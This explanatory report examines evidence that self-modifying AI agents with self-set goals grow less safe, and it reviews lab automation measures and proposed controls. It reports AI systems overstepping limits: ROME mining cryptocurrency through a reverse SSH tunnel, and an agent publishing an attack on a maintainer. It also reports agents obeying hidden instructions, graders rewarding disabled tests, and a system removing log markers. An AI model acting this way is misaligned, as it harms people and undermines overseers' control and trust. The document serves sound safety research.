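So far, the argument that self-set goals and self-modification make each other more dangerous rests mostly on reasoning. Researchers have tested agents that modify themselves, but in most of those tests people chose the tasks. Goals that nobody assigned have appeared mainly in incidents, where there was no unmodified copy of the agent for comparison.

### Agents that became less safe while improving

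In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that has harmful results nobody intended. They tested agents before and after changes to their model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows for each task).

SE-Agent, a coding agent, changed its memory but not its underlying language model. It worked on real software bugs for three rounds and recorded strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then asked it for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without them and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%, so part of the problem was how the agent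 used its memories.

The workflow experiment shows that a harmful change can look harmless. A program called AFlow started with a system that answered coding problems in a single step and revised it over 20 rounds to raise its score. In the highest-scoring version, the model wrote three answers and a final step chose among them, a design that a reviewer could easily approve. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the final step tended to choose detailed answers. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

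Shao and colleagues also tested models from Absolute Zero, a method in which a model trains on problems it writes for itself. The share of safe responses to a set of 400 harmful requests fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four models. One coding model's refusal rate for requests to write malicious programs fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, even though the problems it had practised on were harmless Python puzzles. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

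Memory can produce a sudden change instead. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. Its safety collapsed by round 60. In a related test, researchers wrote the agent's past experiences by hand for 40 cases. Several leading models chose the action that had earned good feedback, at the expense of the user or the company, in more than 60% of cases. Without memory, they never did. The comparison isolates the effect of memory, but the researchers picked experiences that favored the wrong action, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would collect such a memory in ordinary work.

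The results on tools are harder to interpret. Eight models each wrote a tool for one task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. On average, they handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. There is no baseline from agents that started the second task from scratch, and those agents might have written equally careless code.

### Where the SEAgent figures come from

SEAgent operates desktop software by looking at the screen and clicking. Shao and colleagues tested the published models on RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents, and reported that the rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. They used fixed rules to determine whether the agent had completed an unsafe act.

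The changes behind the total varied widely by category. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHA checks. These percentages suggest that some categories contained only about ten cases, so the results for individual categories are unreliable.

An agent that gets better at using software may complete more tasks of every kind, including unsafe ones, so the rise in unsafe completions could reflect more skill, less caution, or both. Shao and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended to do the unsafe thing, and this measure worsened in most categories, which suggests less caution. In one example, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, but the trained one opened an image editor and started work.

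The term "assigned goals" fits SEAgent only loosely. *SEAgent* (2025), its developers' paper, describes a component that reads an assessment of the agent's recent attempts, updates a manual for the software and writes new tasks. Over four phases, the agent made about 4,200 attempts in five programs. Although people chose its purpose, SEAgent chose much of its own practice, as Absolute Zero does. Both systems therefore combine, in a mild form, setting their own goals and modifying themselves. But Shao and colleagues compared each system only with its own starting point, so their results can't separate the effect of choosing the tasks from the effect of training on them.

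### How harmless experience does harm

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested agents that kept the same language model but saved short lessons from past tasks, all of them harmless, and retrieved the three most relevant at each step. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, in a web browser or a simulated household, and counted how often the agents carried them out. In the version with a fixed memory, the rate went up for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

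Any extra text might distract a model from its safety instructions, so as a control, the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out when their memory grew as they worked.

| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
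| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length accounts for little of the increase, which must come mainly from what the lessons contain. An agent that has only done harmless tasks has never needed to refuse one, so all its lessons describe how to get things done. When it receives a harmful request, it retrieves the lessons that look most similar and finds instructions for proceeding. Some concern actions that are safe in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame at home. Others are as general as "open the container and place the object inside". After a year of successful restarts, the maintenance agent would have the same kind of memory, with many notes on how to restart servers and none on when not to.

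Zhao and colleagues also inspected the cases that had flipped from safe to unsafe. In a minority of them, the lessons had mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format. Those agents had looked safe earlier partly because they were failing at the task. This explained 38.9% of the flipped cases for Claude in the household setting and 5% for GPT-4o in the browser. Some of what these studies count as lost safety is therefore gained competence, but the resulting behavior is still unsafe.

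Retrieving more lessons made the agents less safe, and none of the models recovered its original level of safety as its memory grew. The researchers then let the agents learn from 50 harmful tasks as well. Memories of refusing largely prevented the decline in safety, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. An agent that learns from its own history may need examples of refusal, although it will sometimes follow them when it shouldn't.

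### Running a changed agent beside an unchanged one

In 2025, Gao and colleagues noted that no benchmark followed an agent's safety over a long period of self-modification. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues began to fill this gap with *SEABench* (2026). They gave a personal assistant a series of ordinary tasks and let it change its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. They then stopped further changes and compared the assistant on later tasks with a counterpart that had never been able to change.

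On the final set of tests, the self-modified assistants broke a safety requirement in 316 of 720 cases and their unmodified partners in none. This overstates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tasks that the modified assistant would fail and the partner would pass. Across all the candidate tasks they tried, which is a fairer comparison, the modified assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their partners failed 833 (24%). Even this count may be somewhat biased, because the researchers were trying to produce the same contrast each time they revised a task. On 242 candidates, however, only the unmodified assistant failed.

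In the final tests, changes to tools led to failures in 56% of cases, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for changes to memory. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked, when it should have removed them by default. Reading the model's reasoning caught fewer of the failures caused by tools, because the reasoning could look harmless while the tool leaked private information.

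When an agent's changes to itself make it less safe, the user may see only improvement. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) describes self-modified OpenClaw agents that became more likely to obey instructions hidden in the material they were working on. On two tasks that involved sending a summary, these agents still completed the user's own request at least as often as the original agent in 11 of 14 comparisons. In one of these, completion rose from 44.2% to 97.5%. Such changes would pass an evaluation based on user satisfaction.

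Together, these studies support the premise that a self-modification can make an agent both more capable and less restrained. Most measure whether an agent goes along with a harmful request or handles an assigned task carelessly, not whether it forms a harmful goal of its own.

### Mining that nobody asked for

The clearest reported example of an unassigned goal is cryptocurrency mining by ROME, a model that researchers at Alibaba were training to carry out software tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical report, describes how they traced the mining to the model. The company's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers that looked like mining, along with attempts to reach the internal network. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular times, so the researchers compared them with the training logs. Each burst of traffic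 coincided with an episode in which the model was running code, and the logs recorded the model starting the relevant steps.

The model connected to an outside address through a reverse SSH tunnel, which lets an outside computer into a protected system. The model was not asked to open a tunnel or mine cryptocurrency, and it did not need to do either to complete its tasks. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the researchers responded by tightening restrictions.

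The timing is good evidence that the model's actions caused the traffic, but weaker evidence about what the model was trying to achieve. The researchers call the behaviour a side effect of tool use during reinforcement learning. A model could run mining software because it has come to value computing power or because it happened to produce a familiar sequence of commands, and the firewall alert would be the same in either case. Under the earlier test, which assumes that the model had a goal, mining counts as a new task rather than a subgoal, because it served no part of the assigned work and exceeded the model's permissions.

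ROME counts as a fixed system because it did not modify itself. But its developers were training it during the incident, so its weights were changing. We therefore can't infer from the incident what a model whose weights were no longer changing would have done.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, may have set its own goals and modified itself. In February 2026 it submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor potential speed improvement, made in response to an issue labelled as suitable for newcomers. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reported that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the issue was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a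 blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It later posted an apology.

An OpenClaw agent can edit SOUL.md, a text file that describes its character. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces the version that the agent's anonymous operator later shared. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, push back when it is right, support free speech and not be an asshole. The last line reads: "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." The only check in the file is a request that the agent tell the user about any change.

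The operator described the project as a social experiment and told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, write a blog about its work, and set up scheduled jobs that would look for projects, submit code and answer comments. The agent managed those schedules itself. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. By this account, the operator set the broad purpose and the agent chose the projects, bugs and replies. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but kept the agent running for six days afterward.

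Whether the attack was a self-set goal depends partly on how one reads the operator's instructions. The operator had asked the agent to blog often about its work, which included the rejected contribution, but a personal attack went well beyond that request. If the agent acted alone, it moved from an assigned task to a new one.

Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person would struggle to keep that up, so software was almost certainly running. But someone could still have sent the software an instruction during the eight hours before the attack. The posts read like the work of a language model, with invented facts and a lot of text produced quickly, but a model also writes like that when someone tells it what to write.

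Nobody has established who wrote the lines in SOUL.md. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed, but said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agent may have picked up attitudes there and written them into its own instructions. But the line on free speech misspells "amendment", and the line about a programming god uses "Your" instead of "You're". Shambaugh thinks these lines sound like a person wrote them, though other lines resemble a model's writing. He thinks it most likely that the operator wrote some of the file, and that the agent added to it and then carried out the attack without a specific order.

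He puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person posed as an agent at 5%. The 75% includes both the case where the operator wrote the agent's instruction file and the case where the agent rewrote it. The chance that the agent acted alone and had also changed its own instructions must therefore be lower, and he does not estimate it separately.

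Others are more cautious. 404 Media, in *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and noted that people had posed as agents on Moltbook. The AI Incident Database, in its entry for *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), says the agent "Allegedly Published" the post. The operator remains anonymous, has reason to play down their role, and could have invented the file. The agent's own account is also unreliable. In one comment, it seemed to say both that its operator had corrected it and that it was its own operator.

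A dated history of SOUL.md and a log of the operator's messages could settle most of this. Researchers could also run copies of the agent with and without the disputed lines, reject the code they submit, and count how many in each group write an attack. If the lines make no difference, self-modification did not matter to the outcome, even if the agent wrote them.

### An agent advertised as earning its keep

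Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen released in February 2026, is designed to set its own goals and modify itself. Wen advertised it as an AI that earns its own existence, improves itself and replicates without a human. Each agent can edit its own code and start other agents. It also holds a cryptocurrency wallet and pays for its own computing, so whatever its other goals, it has to make money to keep running.

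These are claims about what the software allows. To demonstrate them, an agent would have to cover its costs through its own work, perform better because of its own edits, and produce a copy that did the same. A person still writes the first agent's opening instruction. The stated limits are a short constitution that the agent may not edit, a record of every modification, and a cap on how often the agent can modify itself. None of these requires a person to approve an ordinary change before it takes effect. The constitution comes closest to such a requirement, but the agent still has to interpret it.

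Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that Automaton increases the distance between AI systems and human feedback. He expected such agents to produce low-quality content for now, and feared that the same approach with much more powerful AI would make an irreversible disaster more likely. He also questioned the agents' independence, since they run on models that large companies control. His main objection is to the lack of human review, and it would apply even if Automaton never made a profit.

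### An experiment with four arms

Sorted by who chose the goals and whether the system changed itself, the evidence looks like this.

| | Fixed system | Self-modifying system |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned goals** | The unmodified agents used for comparison | SE-Agent; the agents of Zhao and colleagues; SEABench |
| **Self-set goals** | ROME, if the mining was a goal | Absolute Zero and SEAgent, for practice tasks only; MJ Rathbun, if it acted alone and edited its own file; Automaton, as advertised |

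The Darwin Gödel Machine was also working toward a goal that people had set when it removed the markers from its log. Most of the controlled comparisons are within the top row, and the incidents in the bottom row have nothing to be compared with, so nobody can tell from this evidence whether the combination is worse than its parts.

An experiment could divide copies of one agent into four groups. The first group would receive tasks from people and keep nothing from one task to the next. The second would receive the same tasks but could edit its memory, instructions and tools. The third would choose its own tasks within the same broad purpose but could not modify itself. The fourth could both choose its own tasks and modify itself. All copies would need the same language model, permissions and computing budget. They would run in isolation, and no person would review their goals or changes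 until the end.

The effect of the combination is whatever remains after subtracting the separate effects:

extra harm = (both − self-set goals only) − (self-modification only − neither).

Suppose 10% of the copies with neither ability cause harm, compared with 18% of those that only modify themselves and 14% of those that only set goals. If the two effects add up, 22% of the copies with both abilities should cause harm. If 35% did, the combination would add another 13 percentage points. These figures are invented, and none of the studies so far could measure the real ones.

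The tasks are the hardest part to control, because agents that choose their own may pick riskier ones. Any harm could then come from the tasks themselves or from the loop in which each self-modification affects the next goal. To find out which, researchers could add another group of self-modifying agents and assign them the exact tasks chosen by the agents that both set their own goals and modify themselves. If the two groups did equally badly, the choice of tasks would explain the harm. If the agents that chose their own tasks did worse, the loop would be the more likely cause.

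Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, recommends two precautions, although the survey is about performance, not safety. Researchers should record who supplies the goals, feedback and updates, since systems with the same label differ in all three. The final tests should use goals that the agent cannot influence, because otherwise it may look better by choosing easier ones. Safety tests should also cover more than harmful requests, and could check how far each copy's goals have moved from the root goal and whether the copy still accepts correction.

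Such an experiment would need roughly 900 independent copies in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-percentage-point increase in harm from the combination, if about a quarter of the copies cause harm without that increase. Eight points is about the size of the gap in SEABench's fairer count. At $22,000 each, the cost of one SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the 3,600 copies would cost about $79 million. Starting with agents that change only a few text files would cost much less.

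## AI systems that help build their successors

Most of the agents in these studies changed only their notes, tools or instructions, which takes few resources and doesn't change the underlying language model. AI companies make much larger changes when they train a new model, and they now use their existing models for much of that work. A current model may write training code, build datasets, run experiments and analyse the results. Whether this counts as a system modifying itself depends on how one defines the system.

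### Whether a successor is the same system

Suppose Model A helps a company train Model B. Model A's weights don't change, so if the system is the model, one system has helped make another and neither has modified itself. Salib takes roughly this view, since he treats a successor as a possible rival in his argument that AI will not want to improve itself.

But the same reasoning would exclude the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent edits a copy of its code and the original stays in the archive. It still makes sense to call the whole system self-modifying, because the changed copy goes on to make further changes. The same label fits the company's models as a group if the company gives Model B the job that Model A had.

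One could therefore treat the whole laboratory, including its models, staff, computers and training code, as the system that changes. The laboratory outlasts any one model, and each new model uses the code and experimental records that earlier models helped to produce. Some plans fit this description well. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, envisions "a whole research lab in a data center".

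Counting the staff as part of the system makes the definition of self-modification too broad. A toolmaker that uses its own lathes to build better lathes would also be modifying itself, and nobody worries about that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that "recursive self-improvement" could apply to almost any technology in history if it means only that a technology contributes to its own improvement. Counting the staff also erases the distinction between assigned and self-set goals. A research question that a scientist picks would be a goal the system set for itself, and her approval of a training run would be the system approving its own change, with nobody outside the system to review it.

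It is more useful to define the system as the models and the software that trains and tests them, with people outside it assigning goals and approving changes. If engineers choose the data and the method and a model only writes the code, the engineers are modifying the system. The system is modifying itself if the current model chooses the data, designs the training and starts the run. Today's laboratories are somewhere between these two cases, so it matters which decisions the engineers make and which the model makes.

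### Where a new goal could enter

A goal can enter the process of building a successor when somebody chooses the research question, the measure of success or the new model's training objective.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that its staff still decide what to research, which ideas and results deserve more work, and whether to expand, pause or release a system. As evidence, it sorted the output of its coding agents into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that output in August, although agents were doing more of every kind of work than in January. The small share of planning is weaker evidence than it looks, because a one-line suggestion can determine what a team does for a month.

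Models are already fairly good at smaller choices. gentic.news, summarising a post by Anthropic, reports a comparison of the next steps that models and people chose during research sessions. The best model's choice was better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But a next step is a subgoal within a project that somebody else started, and these figures do not measure how well a model would choose the project.

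People will find it harder to keep control of how success is measured. Researchers judge experiments with evaluations, and evaluations are largely code, which agents write. An agent that writes the test for its own experiment partly decides what counts as an improvement, even if a person chose the research question.

The training objective has the most direct effect on what the next model will aim for. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to write a thousand software repair exercises, each with a small program that grades the answer. If some of those programs accept a repair that merely switches off the failing test, training will reward the next model for switching off tests. The researcher who approves the exercises would have to read the grading programs to notice this. A successor can therefore acquire a goal that nobody chose, even when people set every priority.

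### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman set out OpenAI's two public targets for automating research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The first was an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, and the second is a more capable automated researcher by March 2028.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. The company defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more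 than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The automated researcher is also supposed to work under human supervision. OpenAI argues that such a system could do research on safety and alignment too, which would be a considerable benefit if it worked. But supervising a system that works for weeks is different from supervising one that works for an afternoon, because the longer it goes between instructions, the more of its own tasks it has to choose. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and it wants governments to require companies to publicly track their progress toward it.

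### What "leads" means at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, a more direct measure of how much research the company's models do. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as follows:

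| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL1 and AL2 | Less than at AL3 |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Identifies a problem, decides what work it needs, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement |

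Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured.

The 26% is a share of work, so it does not mean Claude produced a quarter of the progress. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveats that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. A model that overrates the independence of other models would inflate the index.

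The scale is also less informative about goals than about labour. A high-level prompt might be "fix this fault in the training code" or "find ways to make training cheaper". Both could produce work at AL4, but the second leaves Claude to choose the problem, like the maintenance agent whose timer prompts it to find something useful to do. AL5 combines the freedom to choose the problem with the freedom to proceed without approval. An index aimed at unreviewed loops would score these separately, since an AI that picked its own research problems might still wait for a person to approve the result.

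According to figures published by Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked all their actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines records afterward and flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review. About 50 of those reach a person. The second system is meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which is the right thing to look for, but it can detect this only after the agents have acted.

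### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Better models can speed up research on the next models without setting off a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues, who worked out what a runaway process would require, define self-sustaining acceleration as a situation in which AI systems alone can make progress accelerate, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

In their baseline model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. C is the capability of the models, and r is the amount by which researchers and models improve A in a given period. Write e(y, x) for the elasticity of y with respect to x, meaning the percentage change in y that follows a 1% rise in x. Progress in A accelerates by itself if

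e(r, A) + e(r, C) × e(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is usually well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. The second term is the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which then find better algorithms. The total has to exceed 1 because growth is measured in proportion to A. If A rises by 1% and r rises by less than that, the next improvement is proportionally smaller.

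Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three elasticities are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so growth slows unless somebody keeps adding researchers or computers. If models become more useful to research and the second elasticity rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

For real laboratories, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself only if a one-point rise in the score made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts the gain at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, which suggests the loop was not yet sustaining itself in September 2026, though the gain had been rising. The gain could shrink again if people, data or computing power became a bottleneck, so even a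 real acceleration might not last.

This condition does not specify who chooses the goals. A laboratory could meet it while people pick every research question, and a fully autonomous AI researcher could fail to meet it for lack of computers. The 9% is therefore evidence about how fast successors might improve, but provides very little evidence about whether anyone would be directing them.

Newer evidence points to faster progress than that estimate might suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5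 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of a serious bottleneck. People remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants, although METR expected fully autonomous contributions to become more important soon.

The two findings are compatible because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, while Cunningham and colleagues asked what would happen if compute did not grow at all. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about twelve times as productive. If overall progress only doubled, either they overestimated the gain or much of the extra work made little difference to the next model.

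Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

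### Red lines and requests to slow down

At a dialogue in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, agreed on several red lines for AI, in a statement with no legal force. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They counted creating new systems of similar or greater ability as self-improvement, so the red line covers successors. It does not specify who chooses a system's goals, or whether a person must approve each change or could approve a whole research programme once. The form of approval matters a great deal when thousands of agents are at work.

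The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers left the choice of red lines to governments, but gave as one example a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. This ban also targets modification and would bind companies only if governments made it law.

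In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories made a narrower request in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to pace automated AI research, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). Slowing that research would give people more time to examine each successor, but it would not determine who chooses the successor's goals. The letter is a petition, so the government does not have to act on it.

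A law could impose binding limits on AI companies. MINT Research describes a Senate draft that would have let the government go to court to block a model, but it had stalled by the end of July, partly because Anthropic preferred disclosure requirements. That preference is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient and lists automated research as something that could amplify other risks. The same document notes that several states already require companies to publish their safety practices. Those laws are binding, but they don't make companies wait for approval.

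Another way to pace development would be to agree on a limit for the models themselves. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. A shared limit on perplexity would apply to a successor whether people or AI systems had designed it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the figure but objects that it misses everything a model learns after its first stage of training, and that companies prepare text differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't measure a model's goals, which depend heavily on later training.

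### The companies' own thresholds

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research rather than from more computers or other inputs.

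Unlike a threshold based on full automation, one based on speed can cover a laboratory that produces successors faster than anyone can study them, even if people there still approve everything. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

By November, the dispute was about whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, thought it already had. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, but the interval around it includes two, and the threshold also counts progress the company expects. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that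 the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework similarly has one level for accelerating AI research and another for automating the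 work of a whole research team.

These thresholds all concern how much AI contributes to modification. None depends on whether a model chose the research question, so a laboratory could let its models set the agenda without crossing any threshold, as long as progress stayed slow enough. The companies wrote the thresholds, can revise them, and are the first to judge whether they have crossed them. METR can disagree publicly but cannot make Anthropic stop.

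Stopping one model may not slow a laboratory much. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra because of concerns about its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. Other models took up about 85% of that reduction, and the total hardly changed.

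## Limits on what a self-set goal can authorise

The companies' thresholds apply to whole laboratories. Engineers can limit a single agent more directly by letting it choose goals while ensuring that no goal it chooses expands its permissions. If the maintenance agent decides that the booking service needs more servers, that decision should not authorise it to use the company's credit card. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that an agent should work out helpful steps but "should not invent new authority".

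An agent that modifies itself needs a further limit: whatever judges its changes must lie beyond its reach.

*Artificial Id* (2026) applies this to agents whose drives adapt as they learn. The drive may influence what the agent attempts, but something outside the agent determines whether each attempt goes ahead. The paper recommends limiting authority by resource, kind of action, time, budget and risk, and giving the agent its own credentials instead of all its user's permissions. The maintenance agent's credentials might let it restart the booking servers but not the payroll servers, cap the cost at $200 a month, and expire at the end of the quarter.

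The limits also have to cover anything the agent builds. Ferreira points out that if one agent builds another and keeps no authority over it, the new agent is autonomous from its first step.

### Yang's goal stack

Yang's July 2026 proposal, which comes without an implementation, limits both self-set goals and self-modification. Every agent in it works under a digitally signed stack of five goals.

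| Level | Yang's term | In the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Safety constitution, which is immutable | Never destroy customer records |
| G1 | Founding mission | Maintain online services |
| G2 | Owner goal | Keep the booking service reliable |
| G3 | Improvement objective, derived from experience | Spend less time on false alarms |
| G4 | Current task | Investigate tonight's memory alarm |

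A lower level may narrow the levels above it but may not override them. The company's root goal is at G2, and the agent's own goals enter below it. When the owner has not set a new goal, the agent may adopt a subgoal automatically if the subgoal

1. stays inside the goal envelope, meaning the range of purposes already approved;
2. adds no permissions;
3. has measurable criteria for success;
4. has a limit on time or budget;
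5. is reversible.

Larger changes, such as a new mission, need the owner's approval.

Speeding up slow database queries could meet all five conditions, while renting extra servers every month fails at least the second and fourth. The goal "keep recorded incidents low" is harder to exclude because it needs no new permissions, it is easier to measure than reliability, and the agent could try it for two weeks and then stop. Whether it is allowed depends on whether it falls inside the envelope, and Yang leaves open how a program would decide that.

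The design is stricter about idle time. An agent with nothing to do may tidy its memory, replay failed tasks, look for contradictions or run tests, as long as the work stays within its mission and budget, but it has no general permission to look for useful work.

### When a modified version may replace the old one

Yang's agent can propose changes to its memory, instructions, tools and weights. The protected components include the software that enforces permissions, a governor that limits computing time and spending, a broker that issues short-lived credentials, an evaluator with hidden tests, the audit log, and the controls for rollback and shutdown. They run under a separate administrative identity and, for high-risk systems, can run on a separate machine. If a credential has expired or the audit record is incomplete, the action does not go ahead.

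Let A be the current version and A′ the proposed one. The protected components accept A′ only if all of the following hold:

- Perf(A′) − Perf(A) ≥ τp
- Safe(A′) ≥ τs
- Risk(A′) − Risk(A) ≤ τr
- ΔP ⊆ P(approved)
- the record of the change's origins is complete, and a rollback is available.

Perf is performance on tasks held back from the agent, so the new version must improve by at least τp on problems it has not practised. Safe is a score on safety tests, and τs is the minimum. Risk is an estimate of how dangerous a version is, and τr is the largest increase the owner will tolerate in one change. ΔP is the set of permissions the change would add, all of which must already be approved. The agent cannot alter the thresholds or the tests.

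Each condition must hold separately, so a large gain in performance cannot make up for a poor safety score. But the risk condition compares each version only with the one before it. If τr is 0.01, twenty accepted changes could raise the risk by 0.20, just as small losses to a goal accumulate. The minimum safety score stays fixed across versions, so it can stop this accumulation, but only for dangers that the tests measure.

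The maintenance agent's five-minute alarm rule would save time on the held-back alarms, add no permissions and be easy to reverse, so it would fail only if somebody had put short outages into the hidden tests. Yang concedes that hidden tests can be incomplete and that no set of tests can prove an unrestricted self-modifying system safe. The formula also has no term for the agent's goals, so two versions with identical scores could choose different goals, and only the goal stack limits which goals they choose.

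Yang proposes introducing these powers in stages. The first stage allows no lasting self-modification, and changes to the weights or the improvement procedure come last, after the other controls have proved reliable.

### Checking a goal before the agent pursues it

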